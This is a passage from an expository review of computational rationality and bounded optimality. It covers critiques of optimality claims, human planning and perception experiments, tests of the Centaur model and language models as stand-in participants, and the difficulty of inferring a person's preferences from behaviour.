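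Dobromir Rahnev raised this issue in a 2020 reply to Lieder and Griffiths, who present resource-rational analysis as a research method but also write that people's decision mechanisms seem surprisingly resource-rational. Rahnev argues that the method cannot support this claim, because a researcher who follows it keeps trying different limits until the model fits. He adds that people fall short even in simple laboratory tasks, and that a strict test would require describing every environment that shaped a person, including their ancestors' environments.

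Rahnev still considers the method useful. Hardly anyone would try to sprint for 1,000 metres, so people clearly adapt to their limits. A person who jogs that distance probably does not choose the best pace, but measuring how quickly their muscles tire would help explain the pace they do choose. Lieder and Griffiths similarly replied that their method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational.

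Howes, Lewis and Singh assume optimality without testing it, so they take a failed prediction as evidence against some other part of the theory: a person's experience of the environment, the mechanisms that process information, or what the person values. This is a legitimate way to study limits, but a good fit is then not evidence that people are optimal, because the researcher would have kept revising those other parts until the theory fitted.

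### How much freedom does a modeller have?

Howes and colleagues argued in 2009 that assuming optimality prevents a modeller from choosing whichever strategy fits the data.

The button-press experiment shows roughly how much more Wang's model rules out than hand-written rules do. Suppose we record only whether a person crosses early or late in each of the 14 scenarios. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns, and a modeller who writes the rules by hand could produce any of them. Wang's model has about a hundred combinations of visual noise and looming aversion, each with its own best policy. If each policy gives one pattern, the model can produce at most about 100 patterns, or 0.6 per cent of the total, so most patterns would refute it.

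But that calculation takes the list of limits and the form of the reward as given. A modeller who tries 20 combinations of limits and rewards could produce up to 2,000 patterns, or 12 per cent. With no restriction on the reward, the modeller could make any pattern optimal by awarding one point for doing whatever the person did.

Rahnev therefore thinks that claims about human rationality need models specified in advance, with no free parameters. He says very few papers meet this standard. A less strict standard would let researchers measure each person's limits in a separate task, or fit them in one condition and then predict behaviour in another. The models described so far differ widely in this respect.

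| Model | Source of the limits | Test beyond the fitted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pressing a button | Fitted to crossing times | None |
| Pedestrian and driver | Mostly fitted to recorded encounters | Segments kept out of the fitting |
| Touchscreen typing (CRTypist) | Three values fitted to typing | Two new keyboard layouts |
| Menu search | Earlier research | Search without knowing the exact word |
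| Remembering names | Each person's results in a first phase | The same person's free choices |
| Tracing an invisible curve | Two separate tasks | A third task |

Models meet the standard of separately measuring each person's limits less often than any other. Those that meet it describe short laboratory tasks, while models of everyday activities usually use fitted values or averages from earlier research.

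Researchers more often compare variants of a model with and without a limit, as Lewis and colleagues require. These comparisons provide good evidence about limits, but they do not test optimality, because every variant follows the best policy that training could find. To test optimality, researchers would have to hold the limits fixed and compare the best policy with simpler or worse ones.

### Planning under a magnifying glass

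Frederick Callaway and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2022. In their first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each of the 16 places it could visit held −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, hidden until the person clicked on it. Every click cost a three-second wait. A person could stop clicking at any time and choose a route, so the clicks showed which possibilities they had considered and in what order. The best planner maximises

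expected points on the chosen route − λ × number of clicks

where λ is the price of a click in points, which the researchers fitted to each person. They compared this planner with 48 others built from well-known search orders and shortcuts, such as stopping at the first route that is good enough. They also registered their analyses in advance and tested every model on trials that they had not used to fit it.

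On average, people earned 4.94 points more per trial than random clicking would have, and 0.92 fewer than the best planner would have with the same number of clicks. That is about 84 per cent of the possible improvement over random clicking. The optimal model predicted clicks better overall than any of the shortcuts, but it was the best model for 45 people, while one that always explores the most promising route was best for 41. That simpler strategy earns almost as much in this web, so the result barely distinguishes optimal planning from a good rule of thumb.

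The second experiment better separates the optimal model from the simple strategies. When large gains and losses could occur only on the first step, people checked the first step of each route. When they could occur only on the last step, people followed one route to its end before looking at another. Each simple strategy fits one of these patterns, but only the optimal model fits them all. Across four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour better than the simple strategies did in seven of eight environments.

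This is some of the best evidence for the approach, because a model with one main parameter predicted how behaviour would change. But it does little to show whether people planned enough, because the researchers inferred λ, the penalty for each click, from the clicks themselves, and some value of λ would make almost any amount of clicking optimal. They could instead measure how many points each person would give up to skip a three-second wait, and use that as λ.

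People also deviated systematically from the optimal model. The model stops planning mainly when one route is clearly ahead of the next best. This lead also affected when people stopped, but only about a third as strongly.

People differed most strikingly from the model when they could reveal the places in any order. When the size of the rewards did not depend on the step, people clicked on a place after revealing the one before it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the model. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to think about steps out of order. Looking ahead step by step earned almost as much as any other order, so it would be the best choice if thinking out of order took even a tiny extra effort. When the largest rewards were at the end, people looked there first. When they planned a road trip in the fourth experiment, they were more likely to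 look up a city out of order when doing so was more useful. We would expect these patterns if thinking out of order took slightly more effort, and they are hard to explain if people are unable to plan backwards.

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), a study of faster planning, suggests a different kind of shortfall. Trained participants touched a path through rows of disks that scrolled down a screen, with larger disks worth more. After each disk, they could touch only one of the two above it. The researchers compared participants' scores with those of planners that differed in how many rows ahead they looked and how often they replanned. At the slower speed, people did about as well as a planner that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step, or one that looked five rows ahead but replanned only every three or four steps.

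By a rough calculation, adding up every path takes 4 × 2⁴ = 64 additions for four rows and 5 × 2⁵ = 160 for five, so a planner with a fixed capacity could look five rows ahead only by replanning every 2.5 steps. A more efficient method works backwards from the furthest row and keeps only the better continuation at each disk. It needs 10 comparisons for four rows and 15 for five, so replanning every 1.5 steps would be enough. People's trade-off is closer to that of adding up every path, and Snider and colleagues likewise conclude that it is consistent with an exhaustive search of all paths up to a limited depth. People were not boundedly optimal if they could have used the more efficient method, but they may have been if their brains cannot run it.

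### Errors in simple judgements

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of task and found departures from optimal behaviour in almost every kind of perceptual task, including very simple ones. In most of the eight classes, the best response follows mathematically from the noise in the senses and the experimenter's scoring. These departures may be more surprising than shortfalls in planning, which is difficult.

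In one reanalysed experiment, 17 people judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 trials on different days. Both answers were equally likely to be right, but people favoured one of them by a statistically significant margin in 57 of the 68 sessions. The same person tended to favour the same answer across sessions. The group's average was close to optimal even though most individuals were biased, so averages can make people look more optimal than they are.

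However, these biases may have reduced people's accuracy very little. Over 480 trials, a person who gives one answer 55 per cent of the time shows a statistically significant bias. If that person would be right 77.3 per cent of the time without the bias, it lowers their accuracy to about 77.1 per cent. A 60–40 preference lowers it to about 76.1 per cent. Errors this small are evidence that people are not exactly optimal, but they are consistent with people being close to optimal.

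Other failures are harder to dismiss. When one stimulus is more common or earns more points, people usually favour it less than they should, and the shortfall grows as the odds or payoffs become more unequal. Researchers have suggested that people misjudge probabilities, that they cannot find how strongly to favour the stimulus because slightly stronger or weaker preferences earn almost as much, or that they value being right as well as earning points. The last explanation changes what counts as reward, as the explanation for the goalkeepers did.

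Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor gives a cleaner test. Paying three cents for each correct answer instead of one does not change which answers are best, but in several experiments people reported a target more readily when more money was at stake. A fixed penalty for mental effort could explain why they looked more carefully for more money, but it does not obviously explain why they said "yes" more often.

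Rahnev and Denison compare people with a standard that usually includes only one limit, sensory noise. Their review therefore refutes the claim that people are optimal given sensory noise alone, but a model with more limits could still explain many of the findings. They recommend that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain people's successes and errors across many tasks.

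### Is a limit missing, or did optimality fail?

The strongest evidence against bounded optimality would be that a person was able to use a better strategy than the one they chose. If someone switches to a better strategy after a hint or some feedback, and earns more even after allowing for the extra effort, they were not boundedly optimal before.

Research on the search for rare targets comes close to showing that people are not optimal within their limits. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people, even doctors and airport security screeners, miss rare targets too often. But after completing a block of trials with many targets and feedback, people searched for longer and missed fewer targets. Their eyes had not changed, so a limit on what they could see does not explain the earlier misses.

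People who miss targets because they stop searching early may still be doing what is best for them. They may want to finish quickly, and a missed tumour or weapon harms others far more than it harms the searcher. Experimenters could test this by charging people for every miss. If people still stop too early when the charge clearly outweighs the value of the time saved, a preference for speed does not explain the misses.

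A proposed new limit needs its own test, and Rahnev asks for new data and, ideally, new conditions. The slow decisions that Holmes and Cohen traced partly to a poor sense of time would be a good case. Rahnev and Denison explain that deciding somewhat too late loses less reward than deciding too early by the same amount, so someone with a poor sense of time should err on the slow side. Researchers could measure each person's sense of time in a separate task. The people with the least accurate sense of time should be the slowest to decide. If they are not, the proposed limit does not explain the delay.

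A defender of bounded optimality could also argue that people in these cases didn't use the better strategy because finding it would have taken too much effort. But that effort is needed only once, so people who have found a better strategy should keep using it for as long as the task stays the same. Experimenters can check whether they do.

### What if the best policy is too hard to find?

The best policy can be extremely hard to compute. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that POMDPs, the kind of problem used to model pedestrians, belong to a class for which every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. In Callaway's web of 16 hidden rewards, a planner can be in more than four billion states of knowledge. If researchers struggle to compute the best policy, it is unclear how people could have come to follow it.

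Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2018 that the difficulty of finding the policy remains even if people merely act as if they had calculated it. Something must have found the policy, whether evolution, learning or a calculation in the moment, and each of these has limited time. The usual reply, that people only have to run the policy and not find it, is therefore incomplete.

But the proof concerns the hardest problems of this kind, and many everyday tasks are easier. A short formula gives the best aim for an unsteady finger, and Wang's pedestrian learned to cross acceptably in at most 45,000 simulated attempts. The objection is therefore weak for pointing, stronger for planning many steps ahead, and strongest against the general claim that people are boundedly optimal in everything they do.

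If evolution found the policy, people should do well without practice at tasks their ancestors faced. They may do badly in situations new to the species, and practice may not remove their errors. Some visual illusions fit this, since they persist after thousands of trials and even when people know about them. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for cars at 50 km/h, so it cannot fully explain how people cross roads.

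If people learn the policy through practice, beginners should fall short and improve with feedback, and people should do best in situations like those they have practised. Research on combining the senses supports this. When adults judge an object's height by sight and touch, they give each sense a nearly optimal weight, but children do not combine senses optimally until about the age of ten. Adults also do less well with unfamiliar sources of information, such as the slant of a surface felt with one finger. The advantage of immediate feedback in the 2026 eye-movement experiment by Wolf and colleagues also supports this prediction. The biases that lasted through four days of judging tilted patterns do not support it, although they may have affected performance too little for people to notice.

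Practice can also make adults perform worse than children. When two visual cues to the slant of a surface disagree, adults blend them and can no longer use either one separately, while children can. Adults presumably learned to blend the cues because the cues nearly always agree in everyday life. Blending would then be optimal in the environment where people learned it, but it fails in the laboratory.

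The remaining possibility is that people work out a good policy on the spot, using an approximation that needs little computation. If so, they should do reasonably well in new situations straight away and make errors typical of that approximation. Callaway's participants adapted to each environment within 25 trials, far too few to learn about billions of states by trial and error. But the most obvious approximation, which values each click as if it were the last, earned less than people did and generally predicted their clicks poorly. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how people plan so well.

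A sudden change in the task would help distinguish practice from approximation. Suppose people have practised in a web where the large rewards come first, and an experimenter tells them that the large rewards now come last. If they have learned a fixed order of clicking, they should start with the old order and change it gradually as they get feedback. If they work out a new policy from the description, their first click after the change should be at the end of a route.

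## Does it predict better than models trained on human data?

A sudden change in the task is also a good way to compare boundedly optimal models with models trained on recordings of people. A network trained by behavioural cloning, for example, learns regularities in what people did, and its predictions depend on those regularities continuing. Researchers can test both kinds of model on new cases that resemble the training data, such as different people doing the same experiment, and under changed conditions, such as different payoffs or a new keyboard.

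The example of the finger and the 10 mm strip shows why each approach should do better on one of these tests. For an unsteady hand (s = 4 mm) and a penalty of 5 points, the best aim was 7.9 mm. Suppose people are a little too bold and aim at 7 mm. A network trained on enough of their landings will predict 7 mm, while the boundedly optimal model will keep predicting 7.9 mm however much data the researchers collect. If the penalty then falls to 1 point, the best aim becomes 5 + s² ln(2)/10, or 6.1 mm, so the boundedly optimal model predicts a shift towards the centre without any new data. The network still predicts 7 mm because it was trained on only one penalty. It would need recordings that covered many penalties to learn how the aim depends on the penalty.

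In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) expect the same division. They see machine learning as the way to get accurate predictions and resource rationality as the way to get models that apply in new situations.

Research on predicting choices between gambles supports the first half of this claim. In a 2015 contest with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. When Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. But all of these tests used new gambles of a familiar kind, so they don't show whether the second half is true.

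### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, as a text dataset called Psych-101. They then trained Meta's language model Llama further to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the session, and named the result Centaur.

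The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. A value of 0.44 means the model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. A value of 0.56 corresponds to 57 per cent.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
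| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

Centaur predicted behaviour better than established cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments where Binz and colleagues had a model to compare. Part of this lead comes from their fitting each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could use each participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person. Psychologists normally fit cognitive models to each individual, which would have made the comparison closer.

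The second and third rows are more surprising, because theories were supposed to do better under changed conditions. With three slot machines, random guessing would score ln 3, or 1.10, so the cognitive model was barely better than guessing. Binz and colleagues took the model's parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data, which had two machines.

However, this did not test bounded optimality, because nobody stated the participants' limits and recomputed the best policy for three machines. The rival models were mostly fitted descriptions of how people learn and choose, such as prospect theory and simple reinforcement-learning rules. The changes were also mild, since Psych-101 contains experiments with two slot machines and with more than three.

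### Does Centaur use the task?

People often repeat their last choice, or alternate, whatever the task, so a model that exploits these habits can predict well without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform cognitive models even when the task was removed and only the past choices were left. In other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models once the choice history was removed.

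Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks when the text contained only the choices. It beat them on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". They take the "J" result as evidence that Centaur does not understand instructions.

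The last result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do next, and the rest of the text showed that the participant was not answering "J" every time. A good predictor should therefore ignore the instruction to do so. Centaur also predicted best with the full, correct text, so it was using more than past choices.

A much broader test weakens the criticism further. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their improvement over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and the feedback they had received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing, even though the text still included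 the participants' past choices.

The models did worse than guessing, so the altered text must have misled them, perhaps because it was unlike anything in their training. The test may therefore exaggerate how much they normally rely on the missing details. It also used models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Centaur has 70 billion. Even so, past choices alone cannot explain how well models of this kind predict across many experiments, though they may explain much of it in a few.

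Future comparisons would be fairer if each cognitive model included a tendency to repeat the last choice, fitted to individuals. Researchers could then see how much of Centaur's lead remains. Boundedly optimal models usually leave out such habits too, and would need the same addition.

### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Suppose somebody chooses the left slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But a simulated person who follows that rule never switches machines, which is the behaviour the experiment was meant to study.

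*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur for this fault by letting it respond to its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. In a task where the better of two slot machines changed halfway through, Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices did not show this pattern.

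Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for this second task. When their Centaur model made its own choices, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A simulated participant can earn a human-like total while exploring at different moments from people. For trying out an experiment on simulated people, the pattern over time usually matters more than the total.

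Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. People have to work out a hidden rule, which changes without warning. When Centaur made its own choices, it made far more errors than people. A specialised model behaved more like people and predicted their choices better than Centaur did. This is evidence that Centaur generalises poorly to some new tasks. It is weaker evidence that theories generalise better, because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to data from the same test.

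Boundedly optimal models have to generate behaviour without being given the person's previous steps, because researchers compare the behaviour with people's only afterwards. Wang's simulated pedestrian, for example, never receives the real pedestrian's last step. The scores of these models are therefore not comparable with Centaur's scores for predicting one choice at a time.

### What happens without stated limits

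Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in Centaur corresponds to even the most basic limits of the human mind. According to a 2025 *Science* news story, republished by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

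Explicit limits prevent these kinds of failure, but only if the model includes the relevant limit. A simulated person whose memory holds seven digits cannot recall 256, even if no experiment in the training data tested recall of that many. Wang's simulated pedestrian has a reaction delay but no memory limit, so it would be equally implausible in a memory test.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that the same method could fit behaviour that no human shows. Given suitable data, a network could learn to simulate people whose memories improve over time, which no serious theory of memory allows. Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur models human behaviour specifically. In economic games, it predicted human players with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial player with 35 per cent, and people have a similar gap in accuracy. This shows that Centaur learned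 something about people from human data, but it does not answer Orr's objection, which concerns what the method would have learned from other data.

Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, while the participants saw pictures and responded under time pressure. Nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they behave the same way. This difference is central for the models in computational rationality, because blurred vision and unsteady hands have no effect on somebody reading a transcript.

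The Centaur team had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, and they do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply since. The closest thing to a reply is a result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the original Llama by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Its training therefore carried over to new tasks, but this does not settle whether Centaur simulates people well.

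### Language models as stand-in participants

The 2026 paper is mainly about a cheaper practice, asking an ordinary language model to answer in place of people. Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, with data from about 208,000 participants, and tested three families of models on it. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants or to reason step by step.

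Further training to follow instructions or to reason nearly always made the models worse at predicting people. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved.

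Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes the errors and shortcuts that base models had picked up from human writing. This training pushes the models towards perfect rationality, whereas a person with limits would answer differently. A more capable assistant can therefore be worse at predicting human behaviour.

Researchers often try to correct for this by giving the model details about the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details when available. Predictions for individuals barely changed, shifting by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Boundedly optimal models have not solved this problem either, since the typing and walking models both did poorly on differences between age groups.

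In Oh and Gobet's results, training on human choices helped far less once the experiment changed. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, their eight most comparable models scored between 0.51 and 0.54, and models with about a billion parameters or fewer could match Centaur. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the larger models were clearly better. All fourteen of their models beat the best untrained base model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

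This looks like the weakness that Ho and Griffiths expected, but no scores for cognitive models on Psych-201 have been published, so nobody can yet say whether theories do better there. All these tests also used experiments written out as text, so we can learn little from them about how well a language model could stand in for somebody using a touchscreen or a map display.

### Simulated road users

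Traffic researchers usually score a learned model by the distance between its predicted positions and the recorded ones. A model can have a low error on this measure while predicting behaviour that no driver shows. Suppose a car is joining a motorway, and half of the drivers already there move over by 3.5 m to make room while the other half stay in their lane. Predicting a move of 1.75 m gives the lowest squared error, but it puts those drivers on the line between the lanes. The root-mean-square error of that prediction is 1.75 m, compared with about 2.5 m for a model that always predicts one of the two things drivers really do.

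In 2023, Aravinda Srinivasan and colleagues examined learned models of motorway traffic as a psychologist would examine human data. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that models with low errors could still fail to reproduce courtesy lane changes or the way drivers avoid collisions. An engineer who tested a self-driving car against such models might wrongly conclude that other drivers never make room.

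Newer benchmarks score the whole range of simulated behaviour. In the Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo started in 2023, an entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score depends on how probable the real events, including speeds, distances to other road users and collisions, were among the simulated ones, so an entry no longer gains by predicting the average of two manoeuvres. The leading entries in 2025 were all based on networks trained on recorded traffic and scored about 0.78 out of 1. But an average over thousands of ordinary scenes can still hide failures in rare ones, such as when a driver gives way without having to.

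Nobody seems to have entered a boundedly optimal model of road users in this benchmark. Wang and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison on the same traffic data. Their model beat behavioural cloning, but on 34 encounters, which is too few for a fair test of cloning. For typing, Shi and colleagues tested CRTypist on new keyboards, but apparently nobody has given the same test to a network trained on typing records. The central prediction, that boundedly optimal models predict better when conditions change, therefore remains untested against a model well trained on human data.

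### Using one to improve the other

A network trained on human data can help theorists find faults in a theory. Some human behaviour is random, so even a perfect theory would make errors, and theorists cannot tell from the errors alone which ones are avoidable. If the network predicts a response well and the theory does not, the theory is missing something. Mayank Agrawal and colleagues call this method scientific regret minimisation. Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues used a similar method on 82.8 million moves in a game like noughts and crosses in which players need four in a row. Oh and Gobet report that Kuperwajs's network revealed systematic faults in a model of how people plan.

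Binz and colleagues tried the method with Centaur on a study in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. An explanation generated by a language model was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted choices better than this explanation did when people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good.

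The researchers therefore replaced the two steps with a weighted average. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. Halving the weight of each successive expert gives A 1 point and B 0.75. If the average gives this second method weight *w*, B gets 2 − 1.25w, so A wins when *w* is above 0.8. The revised model fitted as well as Centaur (AIC 71.7 against 72.5) and much better than the two-step rule (181.7). Binz and colleagues revised the model and measured its fit on the same participants, so it still needs testing on new ones. It also describes what people do without explaining why. A next step could be to find the limits under which averaging would be the best policy, such as a penalty for attending to each expert's reliability.

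Theory can also restrict what a network learns. In Peterson's study, one network had to follow the form of expected utility theory, with the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to

exp( Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) )

where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *xᵢ*. The researchers left the utility function *u* open and let the network learn it from people's choices. A model that mixed several classic theories in this way eventually predicted as well as the unconstrained network, and needed far less data to become accurate. The same could be done with blurred vision or a reaction delay, by fixing what reaches the network and learning the rest from recordings.

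A third combination starts from a reward and adds the recordings. In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations safely while penalising them for departing from a network that imitated human drivers. The drivers in effect maximise

E[U] − λ D(p‖p_human)

which has the same form as the price on information that Schach and colleagues used, with recorded human behaviour as the default. According to Wang and colleagues, such models have so far left out the limits of human perception and movement.

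The weight λ determines what the model predicts when conditions change. On the strip with the lower penalty, the reward favours an aim of 6.1 mm and the recordings favour 7 mm. A combined model would aim somewhere in between. A person who has begun to adapt to the new penalty but still has the old habit might do the same. With a large λ, the model's aim would stay close to 7 mm. Researchers could choose λ using people's behaviour after one change in the penalty, then test the model on a different change.

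## Can a machine work back from behaviour to what a person wants?

The models described so far start from a reward and a set of limits and predict what people will do. A machine meant to help someone faces the inverse problem of finding a reward and limits that would make the person's observed behaviour boundedly optimal. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and movement researchers usually call it inverse optimal control. This problem is harder than fitting a pedestrian's visual noise, because Wang had already fixed most of the pedestrian's reward.

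Suppose somebody types "hell" and then presses P. They may want a P, or they may have aimed for O and hit the key next to it. A model without motor noise has to conclude that they want a P, because in that model nobody hits a key by accident. Now suppose that people who have typed "hell" want an O 99 per cent of the time and a P 1 per cent of the time. They hit the key they aim for 90 per cent of the time, and when they aim for O they hit P 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this person wanted an O is then

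(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.85

The same problem arises with the finger and the 10 mm strip. If a hit is worth 1 point and a landing below 0 costs *L* points, the best aim is 5 + s² ln(1 + L)/10. A person who aims at about 7.9 mm may have a scatter *s* of 4 mm and mind the penalty as much as losing 5 points. But about the same aim is best for someone with a scatter of 3 mm who minds it as much as losing 23 points, and for someone with a scatter of 5 mm who minds it as much as losing 2, so the aim alone does not show how much a person minds the penalty.

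### Boltzmann choice

Most work on inferring rewards allows for mistakes by assuming Boltzmann choice, a rule that goes back to work by Duncan Luce in 1959. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

p(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of action *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Schach and colleagues derived the same formula from a penalty on information, with every action equally likely by default.

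Under this rule, the frequency of a mistake depends only on how bad it is. For a typist who wants an O, typing Q is as bad as typing P, so the rule makes both equally likely, although P is next to O and Q is at the far end of the row. If a typist makes errors 10 per cent of the time, spread evenly over the other 25 letters, someone who wants an O hits P only 0.4 per cent of the time. The probability that the person in the example wanted an O is then 31 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the model with motor noise, which has the same error rate.

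Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) raise a similar objection about planning in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to find. The harder route is not any longer, so the orange star's value has not changed. Boltzmann choice therefore cannot explain the switch, but a limit on how many steps ahead the agent can look does.

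### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine cannot solve the inverse problem from behaviour alone, however much of it the machine observes. They divide a person into a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it includes all of the person's skills, limits and biases. Even a machine that knows the person's complete policy π knows only that

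p(R) = π

Every possible reward satisfies this equation if the planner is one that produces π regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three solutions that are simple but useless:

- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
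- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The third solution fits the behaviour perfectly, although it sounds absurd. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian may be acting on a wish to avoid a collision, or may want a collision and always do the opposite of what would cause one.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to a reward takes little code, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter description than π. Building any of the three solutions from π also takes little code, so their descriptions are all about as short as possible, and a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. It also cannot distinguish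 a sensible reward from its opposite, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds hardly any code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the true planner and reward need a much longer description than the useless ones, because the true pair includes the exact strength of every human bias. All the comparisons of length depend on using a reasonable programming language.

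Bounded optimality requires people to do as well as they can, so it rules out the driver who always does the opposite. By itself, it does not rule out the other two solutions. Somebody whose limits permit only one policy is boundedly optimal for every reward. A reward for doing whatever the person did makes any behaviour optimal, which is also why critics call the theory unfalsifiable. A machine therefore needs independent information about the limits and a restriction on what the reward can be.

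Armstrong and Mindermann mention computational rationality as a possible source of such information, but expect it to be extremely difficult to use. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That objection is strong if evolution is assumed to have optimised the behaviour, but weaker for skills like typing, which people improve by practising for their own purposes.

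### What extra information helps

Measuring a person's limits separately helps most directly. If an experimenter measures someone's scatter as 4 mm, an aim of 7.9 mm implies that the person minds the penalty as much as losing 5 points.

A second task can replace this measurement. Suppose two people both aimed at 7.9 mm when the penalty was 5 points, and the experimenter lowers it to 1. The first person has a scatter of 4 mm and takes the points at face value, so should now aim at 6.1 mm. The second has a scatter of 3 mm and must weigh each lost point at 4.6 times its face value to have chosen the same aim before, so should now aim at 6.6 mm.

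Both calculations assume that people aim as well as they can. In the timing experiment by Ota and colleagues, people stayed closer to the penalty than they should have. A machine that assumed optimal timing would conclude that they minded the penalty less than the points implied, when they may have misjudged how much their timing varied. Observing more tasks does not remove this problem if the machine assumes nothing about how people plan. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

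The prior knowledge can be an assumption about what people have in common. A machine watching chess players can assume that they all want to win, and attribute the differences between them to skill and time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. People cannot judge this from behaviour alone, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set.

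### Separating blurred vision from preferences

Inverse optimal control can infer rewards and limits together if the researcher specifies what form they take. The method starts with a guess at the unknown numbers, such as the size of the visual noise and how much the person dislikes effort, and computes the best policy for them. It then calculates how probable each step of the recorded movement is under that policy. The researcher knows where the target was but not where the person thought it was, so the method also has to estimate the person's belief and how uncertain that estimate is. Finally, it adjusts the guess to make the whole movement as probable as possible.

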